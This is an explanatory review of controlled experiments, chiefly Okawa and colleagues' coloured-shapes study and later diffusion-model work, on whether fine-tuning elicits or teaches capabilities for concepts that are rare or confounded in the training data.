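# Can fine-tuning teach generative models new capabilities when concepts are rare in the training data?

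## What fine-tuning, capability and concept frequency mean

A generative model learns from a large collection of examples, such as captioned photographs or web pages, and then produces new images or texts of the same kind. Models tend to do well on things that appear often in the training examples, and badly on things that appear rarely or only alongside something else. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Does this give the model a new ability, or does it only bring out one that the model gained in its first training? Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) raised this question in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* with an experiment on coloured shapes.

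The answer matters for safety as well as image quality. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out an ability that a model already has but doesn't show. They add that teaching a model an ability it lacks takes more information, and that the amount needed is easier to predict.

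### How the models produce images and text

Most current image generators are diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes them as two opposite processes. One adds random noise to a training picture until nothing of the picture remains, and the other, which a neural network learns, turns noise back into a picture. According to *Premier* (2026), modern generators use a form called flow matching. Each training step mixes a picture with noise in some proportion, and the network must use the mixture to predict the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a short step opposite to the predicted direction. The image's broad structure forms before its fine detail. The network also receives a condition, usually a caption turned into a list of numbers, so it predicts different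 directions for "goldfish" and "lizard". Many systems strengthen the condition's influence with classifier-free guidance. During training, the program blanks out the caption in a fraction of the steps so that the same network learns to predict with and without it. During generation, the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which makes the images fit the caption more closely but vary less.

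A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(next token | all tokens so far). *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "sun" and very low probabilities to unrelated words. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

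### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest training run, and it produces the base model. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring its predictions a little closer to the real data. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) define it as further training on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives tens or hundreds of thousands of samples as a rough size for fine-tuning datasets, or fewer if the samples are good, compared with billions or trillions of tokens for pretraining.

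The simplest form of fine-tuning on examples adjusts all the weights. The developer collects inputs paired with the desired outputs and trains the model with the same objective as in pretraining, except that for a language model the loss usually includes only errors in the output. If the input is "Square this number. 2." and the output is "The result is 4.", only errors in predicting "The result is 4." count towards the loss.

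LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, uses the same examples but trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, and trains only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 8 hold 65,536 in total, less than half a percent as many. Removing the additions restores the base model. Training so few numbers may limit how much new information the model can absorb.

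Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model produces outputs, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. The scorer may check a mathematical result, or it may be a second network trained on people's rankings of outputs. Developers also use the method on image generators, as in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026). A penalty usually keeps the fine-tuned model close to the base model. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) point out that under a strong penalty, training mostly shifts probability among outputs the base model already produces, and that if no sampled output is ever right, training has no correct output to reinforce.

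### Concepts and how often they occur

A concept is a property or thing that a user can ask for, such as a colour, a count, an animal or a fact. Okawa and colleagues call colour a concept variable, red and blue concept values, and a combination of values, such as "small blue triangle", a concept class. Three variables with two values each give eight classes. The concept distance between two classes is the number of values that differ, so a small blue triangle and a large blue circle are two apart. This measure is crude because a change of shape may be harder or easier to learn than a change of colour.

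Concept frequency is how often a concept occurs in the training data, measured as a count or as a share. Five hundred pictures of tapirs are a fair number to learn from, but a tiny share of a billion pictures. Data are imbalanced when some values of a variable occur far more often than others. The frequencies of individual concepts don't determine how often those concepts occur together. For example, a dataset can contain thousands of pandas and millions of blue objects but no blue pandas.

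Okawa and colleagues illustrate the consequence with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model. It drew lizards and goldfish in unusual colours when asked, but it had difficulty doing the same for a panda and tinted the background or the lighting instead. They suggest this is probably because its training had not included pandas of different colours. The reasoning is presumably that goldfish appear in photographs in several colours, so a network makes fewer errors in training if it handles "goldfish" and the colour word separately. "Panda" by itself already predicts black and white, so a network can fit every picture without learning that a panda's colour could change. The same problem would arise with any rare animal whose few pictures all happen to show one colour. Okawa and colleagues also mention a rival explanation, that the network that turns the caption into numbers may fail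 to keep animal and colour apart. To exclude it, they gave their own small models a code for each concept instead of a caption.

A training set is confounded when two concepts occur together in it, so that a wrong rule fits the data as well as the right one. If every small object in the data is a triangle, the rule "small means triangle" produces no errors on that data. A model that follows the wrong rule on new requests misgeneralises. Okawa and colleagues call confounded set-ups "adversarial", though they involve no attacker.

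### Three tests of generalisation

In the easiest test, the model has to produce new samples of what it trained on. If the data contained large red circles, the model should draw more of them in new positions. Success rules out very little, since a model that has memorised its training pictures can come close.

Compositional generalisation is more demanding because the model must produce a combination that never occurred in training, although each part did. For example, a model trained on red circles, red triangles and blue circles should be able to draw a blue triangle. Okawa and colleagues use concept distance to define this as success on a class at least one step away from every class in the training data. The definition must also require that each part occurred in training, because a green triangle is one step away from a red one even when the data contain no green.

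That green triangle belongs to the third test, which concerns values outside the trained range, such as a colour never shown, an object larger than any in the data, or a number longer than any in the exercises. Jain and colleagues give the example of an electronic circuit that adds 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255. If the input is 300, a circuit that keeps only the last eight bits treats it as 44, so adding 5 gives 49, a valid 8-bit number but the wrong sum. The circuit can add, but only over a stated range, and the same qualification applies to a neural network. If a paper reports "generalisation" without naming the test, the word could refer to anything from handling a slightly shifted circle to doing arithmetic on numbers of unlimited length.

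### What a failure or a better score can prove

Researchers do not agree on what a capability is. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it by behaviour, requiring performance to stay clearly above a baseline across similar questions and small changes of wording. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Taken literally, this counts every ability that fine-tuning brings out as absent, even where ten examples are enough. Jain and colleagues instead say that a model has a capability over a range of inputs if a simple linear readout, trained on the activity of one of its layers, recovers the right answer throughout that range, whatever the model finally outputs. Their definition suits the present question better because it allows for an ability that the base model has but ordinary prompts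 do not reveal. However, such readouts can mislead, so Jain and colleagues back them up with other methods.

A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes: an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording, or a grading program that misreads the answer. A model that succeeds in one try out of a hundred will nearly always fail a single test, but it has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two hundred independent tries. Language models also give almost any text some probability, however small. Li and Liu conclude that the question of what a model can produce makes sense only relative to a budget of tries and computing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise sorts tasks by the probability of success, into practically impossible, unstable and reliable ones.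 Repeated sampling can also mislead, because enough tries at a yes-or-no question will always produce the right answer by luck.

A better score after fine-tuning is just as ambiguous. Even if success rises from one percent to ninety, the model may already have had the ability. Donoway and colleagues note that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and that accuracy can improve with more data in either case. They and others have proposed formal measures to distinguish the two. Sometimes the model has learned only the format. Suppose a base model answers multiple-choice questions correctly in full sentences, but scores zero because the grading program accepts only a single letter. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples of the letter format will raise its score without adding any knowledge of the subject.

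### What fine-tuning can do to a model

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an image generator on fifty pictures of blue pandas, and the model then generates blue pandas. There are four possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same run.

The base model may already have been able to recolour animals, in which case fine-tuning made this ability available for pandas, which is called elicitation. Evidence for this would be that the fine-tuned model can also produce red and green pandas, which the fifty pictures do not contain. Jain and colleagues use "wrapper" to mean a small, local change that redirects an old capability and leaves it otherwise intact. Some researchers expect most fine-tuning to be elicitation. For example, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes base models as already capable and later training as adding little.

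Teaching gives a model a capability it lacked. The clearest case would be an animal absent from the pretraining data, whose appearance the model has to learn from the fine-tuning images. Li and Liu argue that knowing the fine-tuning method is not enough to tell whether a model has been taught. Fine-tuning on examples can pass on new abilities if a stronger system wrote the examples, while reinforcement learning may only amplify existing behavior unless search, tools or other new information expand what the model can reach.

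Or the model has learned a shortcut, a rule that fits only the new data. If it has learned that "panda" means "blue panda", its output will still match the fifty pictures, but it will fail when someone asks for a red panda or an ordinary one. Text models can learn shortcuts too. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a model that has to follow the mood of a story can often succeed by spotting negative words, but this fails on a cheerful passage that contains some.

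Overwriting is the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. For example, a model may learn to generate blue pandas but become worse at generating goldfish. Textbooks call this catastrophic forgetting, and developers commonly guard against it by mixing old data into the new. A loss can also be only apparent. Jain and colleagues test for this by briefly training the model on its original kind of data. If the old ability returns within a few steps, fine-tuning had hidden it rather than erased it.

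Some kinds of evidence distinguish these outcomes better than others. In experiments on small models, researchers choose every training example, so they know what was missing. Okawa and colleagues compare such models to the mice and fruit flies of neuroscience, which yield hypotheses about larger brains. Mathematical accounts show what follows from stated assumptions. Studies of web-trained models measure how concept frequency in real data correlates with performance, but they do not isolate the cause. Fine-tuning experiments on large models test the remedy on the kind of model people use, but outsiders often cannot search the base model's training data.

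## The experiment with coloured shapes that raised the question

Okawa and colleagues used pictures of circles and triangles to study why an image generator can't draw a new combination such as a blue panda. Studying this with web pictures would mean searching billions of them, removing some and training the model again. With simple shapes, the researchers could choose which kinds of picture a training set contained and how many of each, then test which new combinations the model could draw. They also fine-tuned a model that had learned a wrong rule, to see whether a few more examples would correct it.

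### Images, model and scoring

The data consist of 5,000 computer-rendered pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels with a single object on a blank background. The object is a circle or a triangle, large or small, and red or blue, which gives eight concept classes. Okawa and colleagues place the classes at the corners of a cube, which they call a concept graph. Classes joined by an edge differ in one concept, so concept distance can be counted in edges.

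Each class has a three-digit code for its shape, size and colour, in that order. The table lists the classes and two of the training sets. For each unseen class, a number shows how many steps separate it from the nearest class in training.

| Code | Class | Ordinary set | Confounded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | large red circle | in training | in training |
| 100 | large red triangle | in training | in training |
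| 010 | small red circle | in training | 1 |
| 001 | large blue circle | in training | in training |
| 110 | small red triangle | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | large blue triangle | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | small blue circle | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | small blue triangle | 2 | in training |

The paper labels 001 a small blue circle in its list of the confounded classes, but a large blue circle elsewhere. It must be large, because a small circle in the training data would have contradicted the wrong rule that the model learned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* and likewise took 010 to be a small red circle, which fits the order of shape, size and colour.

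The generator is a small diffusion model built on a U-Net, a network that condenses a picture in stages and then expands it, with direct connections between matching stages. It receives a noisy picture and a class code and learns to predict the noise. A separate layer turns the code into a list of numbers, which the network joins to its internal version of the picture at each stage of the expansion.

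To score the model, Okawa and colleagues generated 50 images for each class and ran them through three linear classifiers, or probes, one for each concept. They had trained the probes on the original pictures, and the probes made no errors on test pictures. An image counted as correct only if all three probes gave the requested values, so a random choice of values would pass one time in eight. Each probe can output only two values, so the shape probe would label even a shapeless smudge as a circle or a triangle. The researchers therefore compared the probes' outputs with the average of the generated images, and the two agreed. With 50 images per class, a difference of a few percentage points could still be due to chance.

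### New combinations appear in order of distance

On the ordinary set, the model eventually drew all eight classes, including the four it had never seen. It learned them in order of concept distance, starting with the classes in the training data, then those one step away, and finally the small blue triangle, which is two steps away.

By the fourth epoch (pass through the training data), the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. Until about the tenth, it drew mostly red objects when the code specified blue. Around the twentieth, it began to produce blue objects in classes one step from the training data, and around the fortieth it produced small blue triangles. The order was the same when Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth concept. The main results were also similar when they removed the network's attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence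 each other.

They attribute the delay to imbalance, since three of the four training classes are red. But three of the four also contain large objects, and three contain circles. Blue objects, small objects and triangles were therefore equally rare if the classes had equal numbers of pictures, yet the model learned to draw small objects and triangles sooner. Rarity may slow learning, but it can't explain why colour came last, so something about how this network handles colour must have contributed.

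The scoring rule explains part of the sudden jump in performance on the small blue triangle. A model that gets shape and size right in every image but always draws red scores zero. The score starts to rise only when the model begins to get the concept it learns most slowly right, even if it has been improving steadily on the others. Success rates also multiply, so a model that gets each concept right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, gets all three right only 51 percent of the time. Okawa and colleagues add a simple formula for how such delays grow with the number of concepts.

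They recommend continuing training after the model has mastered its training classes. *Exploring Diffusion Models on a Synthetic Task*, their blog post about the experiment, gives the same advice for the sake of fairness to groups that are rarely pictured. The benefit of longer training also complicates any test of fine-tuning. If pretraining stopped at epoch 20, the model would start producing small blue triangles after about twenty more epochs on the same four classes, without any new kind of training picture. A researcher who fine-tuned that model on extra data might credit the data with an improvement that came from the extra training time.

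Okawa and colleagues also checked the order of learning on photographs. They trained a model on 15,000 portraits from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels and labelled by gender, smile and hair colour. The results partly matched those for the shapes. Among unseen combinations, accuracy generally rose earlier for those one step from the training data than for the one two steps away. The model also learned to generate men, the less common gender in the data, later than women, and the delay grew with distance from the training data. But accuracy on one unseen combination rose before accuracy on the training classes, which the researchers attribute to the surplus of women. Some classes never reached full accuracy, which they attribute to limited training time.

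The faces were also scored less reliably than the shapes. On real photographs, the three classifiers were right 96 percent of the time for gender, 86 percent for smiling and 95 percent for hair. If their errors are independent, even flawless portraits would be marked correct on all three only about 78 percent of the time. The experiment with portraits tested the order of learning, so the evidence on fine-tuning comes from the shapes alone.

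### How many examples a concept needs

In a further experiment, Okawa and colleagues varied the number of pictures of one class from 0 to 300. When they varied 001, the large blue circle, about ten pictures were enough for the model to start changing colour on request. When they varied 100, the large red triangle, it learned to change shape only past a higher threshold, which they mark on a graph without giving a number in the text. (The blog post names size as the concept that needs more examples, but a large red triangle differs from a large red circle in shape.)

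In both cases, the model needed more examples to produce unseen combinations than to produce the classes in the data. Okawa and colleagues conclude that memorisation comes first, so a model may reproduce its few pictures of a rare concept before it can combine that concept with anything else. They also suggest that developers might not need to filter every harmful picture out of a training set, as long as the number left stays below the threshold.

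The model mastered colour last, yet colour needed the fewest examples. The number of training passes a concept needs is evidently a poor guide to the number of pictures it needs. The threshold may also depend on how long training lasts, since the researchers found that combinations of rarer concepts needed many more training steps. The experiment can't be used to tell whether the number of pictures of a class matters or their share of the training data, because adding pictures of one class raises both.

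A developer can make a concept more frequent by adding pictures of the same class or by showing the concept in more combinations. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, compared the two on a larger set of shapes and colours. They trained diffusion models from scratch on about 15,000 images and varied how many colours each shape appeared in. With an average of two colours per shape, the models drew about 40 percent of unseen combinations correctly. With four, accuracy ranged from 59 to 100 percent, and with six or more it was 100 percent. Adding more pictures per combination did not consistently improve accuracy. A model may therefore learn more from 500 pictures of pandas in several colours than from 500 pictures of blue pandas.

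The two studies differ on how much variety is enough. In Okawa and colleagues' ordinary set, all the triangles were red, yet the model still learned to draw blue ones. This is very thin coverage by the standard of Sethi and colleagues. A likely reason for the difference is that each concept in the older experiment has only two values, so a network that has learned to turn a red circle blue has few other changes to confuse with that one. The networks also differ, since Sethi and colleagues mainly used transformers.

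### The confounded set

The confounded set contains 000 (a large red circle), 100 (a large red triangle), 001 (a large blue circle) and 111 (a small blue triangle). Every shape, size and colour occurs in the set. After training on it, the model drew small triangles when asked for 010 (a small red circle) and 011 (a small blue circle).

The training data make this error less surprising. In them, the size digit is 1 only for the small blue triangle, so the rule "small means triangle" fits the data as well as a rule that treats size and shape separately. The two rules give different results only for requests the data don't contain, such as 010. The shape digit in 010 specifies a circle, but this model followed the wrong rule and drew a triangle. Presumably training strengthens any internal link that helps to predict the picture, so it strengthens a link from the size digit to triangles along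 with the correct link from the shape digit.

Rarity does not explain the failure, because "small" also occurs in only one class of the ordinary set, the small red circle, and the model trained on that set learned to draw small triangles without having seen any. Concept distance doesn't explain it either, because every class missing from the confounded set is one step from the training data, while the ordinary set leaves out one class that is two steps away.

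The two sets differ in which other concepts appear with "small". In the ordinary set, the small red circle differs from the large red circle only in size, so the network can learn from this pair of classes what the size digit does. In the confounded set, the only small object differs from every large one in at least two concepts, so the network has to infer which digit caused which change.

Results in the paper's appendix count against this explanation. Okawa and colleagues also trained models on mirror images of both sets, made by flipping the cube from top to bottom or from left to right. Training on one mirrored confounded set gave correct images for every class, while training on one mirrored ordinary set produced the familiar error, with triangles for 010 and 011.

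The errors help to identify the flips, because a model would be unlikely to get 010 and 011 wrong if it had trained on them. Of the possible single flips, only a flip of shape keeps both classes out of the ordinary set, and only a flip of colour keeps both out of the confounded set. If the paper draws all its cubes in the same orientation, the remaining two layouts follow. On this reconstruction, the six training sets compare as follows.

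| Training set | Classes | Only small object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 000, 100, 010, 001 | red circle | all classes correct |
| Ordinary, colour flipped | 001, 101, 011, 000 | blue circle | all classes correct |
| Confounded, shape flipped | 100, 000, 101, 011 | blue circle | all classes correct |
| Confounded | 000, 100, 001, 111 | blue triangle | triangles for 010 and 011 |
| Confounded, colour flipped | 001, 101, 000, 110 | red triangle | triangles for 010 and 011 |
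| Ordinary, shape flipped | 100, 000, 110, 101 | red triangle | triangles for 010 and 011 |

The model failed whenever the only small object was a triangle and succeeded whenever it was a circle, whether or not the set contained a pair that isolates size. All six sets are consistent with a wrong rule, since "small means circle" fits the successful sets just as well as "small means triangle" fits the others. Okawa and colleagues mention that the model tends to draw small objects as triangles rather than circles, though the reason is unclear. It seems that the confounding only made the error possible and that a bias in the network determined whether it occurred.

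### Could the network have learned the right rule?

If the four confounded classes held too little information to work out the other four, the failure would be the fault of the data. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give a condition under which the information is sufficient. They assume that each concept contributes a separate term to a picture's probability. For a picture x and concept values z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability is proportional to

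exp(−[E₁(x, z₁) + E₂(x, z₂) + E₃(x, z₃)]).

Each E is an "energy", which is low when the picture fits the requested value. Mahajan and colleagues prove that if a model of this form matches the true probabilities on its training classes, it also matches them on any class whose code is a weighted sum of the training codes, provided that the weights add up to one. In one of their examples, which uses photographs of birds, a model of this form that matches the probabilities for landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water also matches them for waterbirds on land.

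The same arithmetic covers the confounded set. For the small blue circle, 011 = 111 − 100 + 000. Going from a large red circle to a large red triangle changes only the shape, and undoing that change turns a small blue triangle into a small blue circle. For the small red circle, 010 = 111 − 100 − 001 + 2 × 000. The two remaining classes follow similarly, so four kinds of picture are enough to determine all eight. But this holds only for a model restricted to representing the concepts as separate terms. A U-Net can combine them in other ways, and Mahajan and colleagues tested classifiers rather than image generators.

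Zhang and colleagues showed that an ordinary U-Net can learn the right rule too. They trained one on the confounded set, with no additional pictures or fine-tuning, and changed only the size of its random starting weights. With the usual starting weights, the model drew triangles for 010 and 011, as in the original experiment. As they made the starting weights smaller, the triangles gradually gave way to circles.

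Zhang and colleagues set each starting weight to a random number between −1/d^γ and 1/d^γ, where d is the number of inputs to the layer and γ is normally 0.5. For a layer with 256 inputs, the limit is 1/16, and raising γ to 0.8 reduces it to about 1/84. They argue that small starting weights steer training towards simpler solutions, in which many neurons do the same job, and that rules for separate concepts are simpler than a memorised list of combinations. They support this with measurements on language models that learned arithmetic. For the coloured shapes, they show sample images at several settings but report no success rates.

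The model could therefore have learned the missing capability from the original data, so its inability to draw small circles is weaker evidence that the data was inadequate. But this doesn't help a developer who already has a faulty base model, because the starting weights can't be changed after pretraining.

### The attempted repair

Okawa and colleagues took the model trained on the confounded set and fine-tuned it with one missing class at a time, first 101 (the large blue triangle), then 010 and 011 (the small red and small blue circles). The model still produced small triangles after fine-tuning. With 101, it failed to learn to vary size even when the learning rate was as high as in the original training. With 010 or 011, the new class overwrote existing concepts, so that the model lost, for example, the colour and shape it had previously got right for 101.

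The three classes don't provide the same information, which affects what each failure can prove.

| Added class | Wrong rule it contradicts | Wrong rule that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| 101, large blue triangle | a blue triangle is always small | a small object is always a triangle |
| 010, small red circle | a small object is always a triangle | a small blue object is always a triangle |
| 011, small blue circle | a small object is always a triangle | a small object is always blue |

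Pictures of large blue triangles can't correct this error. They show that blue triangles come in more than one size, but they contain no small objects, so the rule "small means triangle" still fits all the data. The same ambiguity would remain if a model were trained from scratch on the original four classes plus 101. When the model still draws small triangles after fine-tuning on 101, the cause may be the choice of pictures rather than a weakness of fine-tuning.

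The small red circle contradicts the rule. If the model trained on it together with the four original classes, the data would include the whole ordinary set, from which a fresh model learned all eight classes. The only small objects would be red circles and blue triangles, so a model could still draw a triangle when asked for a small blue circle. Adding the small blue circle instead would address that case, but every small object would then be blue, so the model might draw a blue circle when asked for a small red one.

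A good repair set would probably contain both small circles and the old classes. It is uncertain whether the actual test included the old classes. Okawa and colleagues write in one place that they added 101 to the dataset, but they don't describe mixing old pictures with new ones. If the fine-tuning data contained only small red circles, every request was the same, and the network could have drawn a small red circle in response to every code without producing any errors. One would expect such training to make the network lose the other classes, especially at a high learning rate.

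### Is fine-tuning generally insufficient?

Okawa and colleagues limit their claim to the confounded task, and their results don't prove that fine-tuning generally can't repair what pretraining got wrong. In an early abstract of the study, they report only that learning and composing capabilities is "difficult under correlations", and don't mention fine-tuning.

The evidence for the narrower claim is a single figure from one very small model. It is hard to judge how much such a figure could vary between runs, but experiments by Sethi and colleagues give reason for caution. They trained ten models, identical except for the random seed, to draw arrows at angles outside the training range. Four succeeded across the whole range, with average errors below two degrees. Three had errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and three had errors of more than 30 degrees near the angle farthest from the data.

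The small model in the experiment also differs from large ones in its training data, which included only one kind of small object. A generator trained on web pictures has examples of small dogs, small cars and small houses, so it may already represent size separately from shape in most cases and go wrong only for a few objects. Fine-tuning could then extend an existing ability to those objects, which would be elicitation. The model in the experiment would have had to learn from the new pictures that size and shape are separate. That is a harder task for fine-tuning, so a failure there is weak evidence about large models.

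It is also unclear whether an overwritten model that draws small red circles for every code has lost its other concepts or whether a small change is blocking them. Briefly retraining the model on the original data, as Jain and colleagues did, could have distinguished these possibilities, but Okawa and colleagues report no such test.

A stronger experiment would fine-tune the faulty model on small circles mixed with the four original classes, repeating this with several random seeds and learning rates. It would also train fresh models on the same mixture for comparison. If only the fresh models drew all eight classes, the obstacle would be the wrong rule learned in pretraining. If neither did, the problem would be the mixture or the network.

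## Later controlled experiments with diffusion models

The 2023 experiment did not settle whether its faulty model had a hidden ability to draw small circles, or whether the number of pictures of a concept matters more than their share of the data. Four later studies trained small image generators on data the researchers had designed, changing one property at a time. One of them also fine-tuned a large public generator. None reused the confounded training set, so they provide only indirect evidence about the failed repair, by identifying other causes of failure.

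### Abilities that ordinary requests don't bring out

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that a half-trained model may already be able to draw small blue circles even if it draws a small red one when asked for a small blue one. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each class, and tested them on small blue circles throughout training.

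They requested the missing class in three ways. An ordinary request gave the network the colour and size values in the same form as in training. For "overprompting", they exaggerated the colour, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. For a latent intervention, they changed the numbers that the network computes from the request by adding or subtracting the component for a concept such as blue.

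Some of the five training runs reached nearly 100 percent accuracy with ordinary prompts after about 8,000 steps, while others failed. All five produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps with overprompting or latent interventions.

The push towards blue did not work before about 6,000 steps, so the network must have changed by then. This suggests that the push reveals an ability instead of supplying it. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished network that processes the request and transplanted it into earlier versions. In runs where the finished network responded to ordinary requests, those requests began to work with the transplant at about the same point in training as the interventions did. Apparently the network could already draw the circle by then, and the remaining training mostly connected the request to that ability.

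A model may also never learn to connect a prompt to a capability it already has. One model trained on celebrity portraits, none of which showed women with hats, still failed to draw them when prompted after two million training steps. Latent interventions did produce them, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. If fine-tuning on a few pictures of women in hats fixed this failure, it would be eliciting an existing capability rather than teaching a new one, no matter how poorly the model had scored before.

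Okawa and colleagues tested their faulty model only with ordinary class codes, so it may have been able to generate small circles that those codes did not elicit. But there is less reason to expect a hidden ability in this model than in Park and colleagues' model, because Park and colleagues' training data included pairs of classes that differ only in colour or only in size, while the confounded set has no pair that differs only in size.

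Park and colleagues also offer a reason why some concepts take longer to learn than others. They define the concept signal of a concept zᵢ as

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|,

where G is the process that turns concept values z into a picture. The signal is large when a change in the concept changes the picture a lot. When they increased the contrast between red and blue, the models learned colour in fewer steps, and a larger difference between the two sizes did the same for size. If one signal was much stronger than the other, the model at first got only the stronger concept right, and its images of the unseen class resembled a class from the training data. This could explain why colour came last in the 2023 experiment although blue was no rarer than small objects or triangles. If so, a concept can look rare to the network when it merely affects few pixels or affects them weakly.

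### Missing labels and the form of the output

A caption can omit a concept that the picture shows, as people seldom write "black and white panda" under a photograph. Park and colleagues imitated this by removing the colour from some of the labels for red triangles. With all labels intact, the model could draw a blue triangle, which it had never seen. As they removed the colour from more labels, the triangles it drew when asked for blue ones turned purple and then red. When half of the labels lacked the colour, ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100 percent accuracy after about 1,000.

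Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, tested labels and training methods on the ordinary set of coloured shapes from 2023, with 1,500 pictures of each training class. They compared two kinds of generator, DiT and MaskGIT. DiT, a diffusion transformer, predicts noise as continuous numbers. MaskGIT divides a picture into patches, replaces each patch with the number of an entry in a learned codebook, and predicts the entries hidden during training. It treats each entry as a separate category, so predicting a similar entry counts as just as wrong as predicting an unrelated one.

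The table gives the percentage of correct images. "Partial text" means that the training captions sometimes left out a concept.

| Model | Form of the request | Training classes | One step away | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | concept values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| DiT | text | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| DiT | partial text | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT | concept values | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
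| MaskGIT | text | 84.1 | 52.0 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT | partial text | 85.2 | 19.9 | 0.3 |

The first row supports the 2023 finding that four classes can be enough to learn all eight, and extends it to a different network. The other rows show how easily this success is lost. All six models trained on the same classes, so differences in concept frequency can't explain the results. A score near one percent is far below chance, so the model was consistently following a wrong rule. Text also made DiT worse at its training classes, so part of the damage was not limited to the classes it hadn't trained on.

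To find out which difference between DiT and MaskGIT mattered, Farid and colleagues tested models that combine features of the two. Hiding patches did no harm as long as the model predicted continuous values. Replacing the choice among codebook entries with a continuous prediction produced the largest improvement. Changes to MaskGIT's learning rate, depth, batch size and training time did not make it succeed on the class two steps away. An additional training objective, in which the network predicts its own continuous internal values for hidden patches, improved MaskGIT, but it still performed worse than DiT.

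Removing each concept at random from ten percent of DiT's training prompts was also enough to make several unseen classes fail, even though the test prompts were complete. In a typical error, the model drew a large red triangle instead of a large blue one. Fuller captions for the existing training images might fix such a model.

Sethi and colleagues found a possible case of this in public text-to-image models. They prompted eight models for red circles of a stated diameter, and none did better than chance. Web pictures contain objects of every size, but few captions give the fraction of the frame an object fills. A concept can therefore be common in the pictures and almost absent from the captions.

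### Skewed data and the difficulty of counting

The 2023 results suggest that a model will have trouble with whatever is underrepresented in its data. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, using simple rendered scenes for three tasks. In attribution, the model must draw a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. In spatial relations, it must place a second sphere at one of ten angles around a brown one. In counting, it must draw between one and ten identical spheres.

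The experiments used a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, each with about 90 million weights, trained on 2,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images. In the uniform datasets, every class was equally common. In the skewed ones, the most common class had about 7.5 times as many images as the rarest. This skew was based on the frequency of number words in LAION-2B, a large public collection of captioned web images. For attribution, the skew applied to the colour of the sphere.

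Attribution and spatial relations stayed above 90 percent in every condition. The tests weighted ten classes equally, so an average above 90 percent means that not even the rarest class failed completely. Counting was nearly perfect with 2,000 images, fell sharply with 10,000 and 50,000, and recovered with 100,000. The pattern was similar for uniform and skewed data, although skew made the failures worse.

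The good scores at 2,000 images are misleading because nearly all the generated images were close copies of training images. Jeong and colleagues count a generated image as memorised if its pixel distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With 10,000 images, the counting model could no longer memorise the scenes, but it still had too few to learn to draw a given number of objects in new positions.

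Rarity can't be the main reason for this failure. The uniform training set of 10,000 images had 1,000 for each number of spheres, yet the U-Net drew one sphere correctly every time and ten correctly in only 44 percent of cases. Large numbers are therefore harder to draw even when they are just as common. Jeong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 is better at drawing the numbers that captions in web data mention more often. Because large numbers are also rarer in those captions, this correlation probably overstates the effect of rarity.

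Much of the difficulty comes from letting objects appear anywhere in the picture. When Jeong and colleagues added more objects to the attribution and spatial tasks, accuracy with 10,000 images also fell, though less than for counting. Counting improved greatly when they confined each sphere to its own sector of the picture. In a version with cars and varied backgrounds, 10,000 images gave 70 percent accuracy with random positions and 99 percent with fixed sectors. With random positions, even 100,000 images gave only 87 percent.

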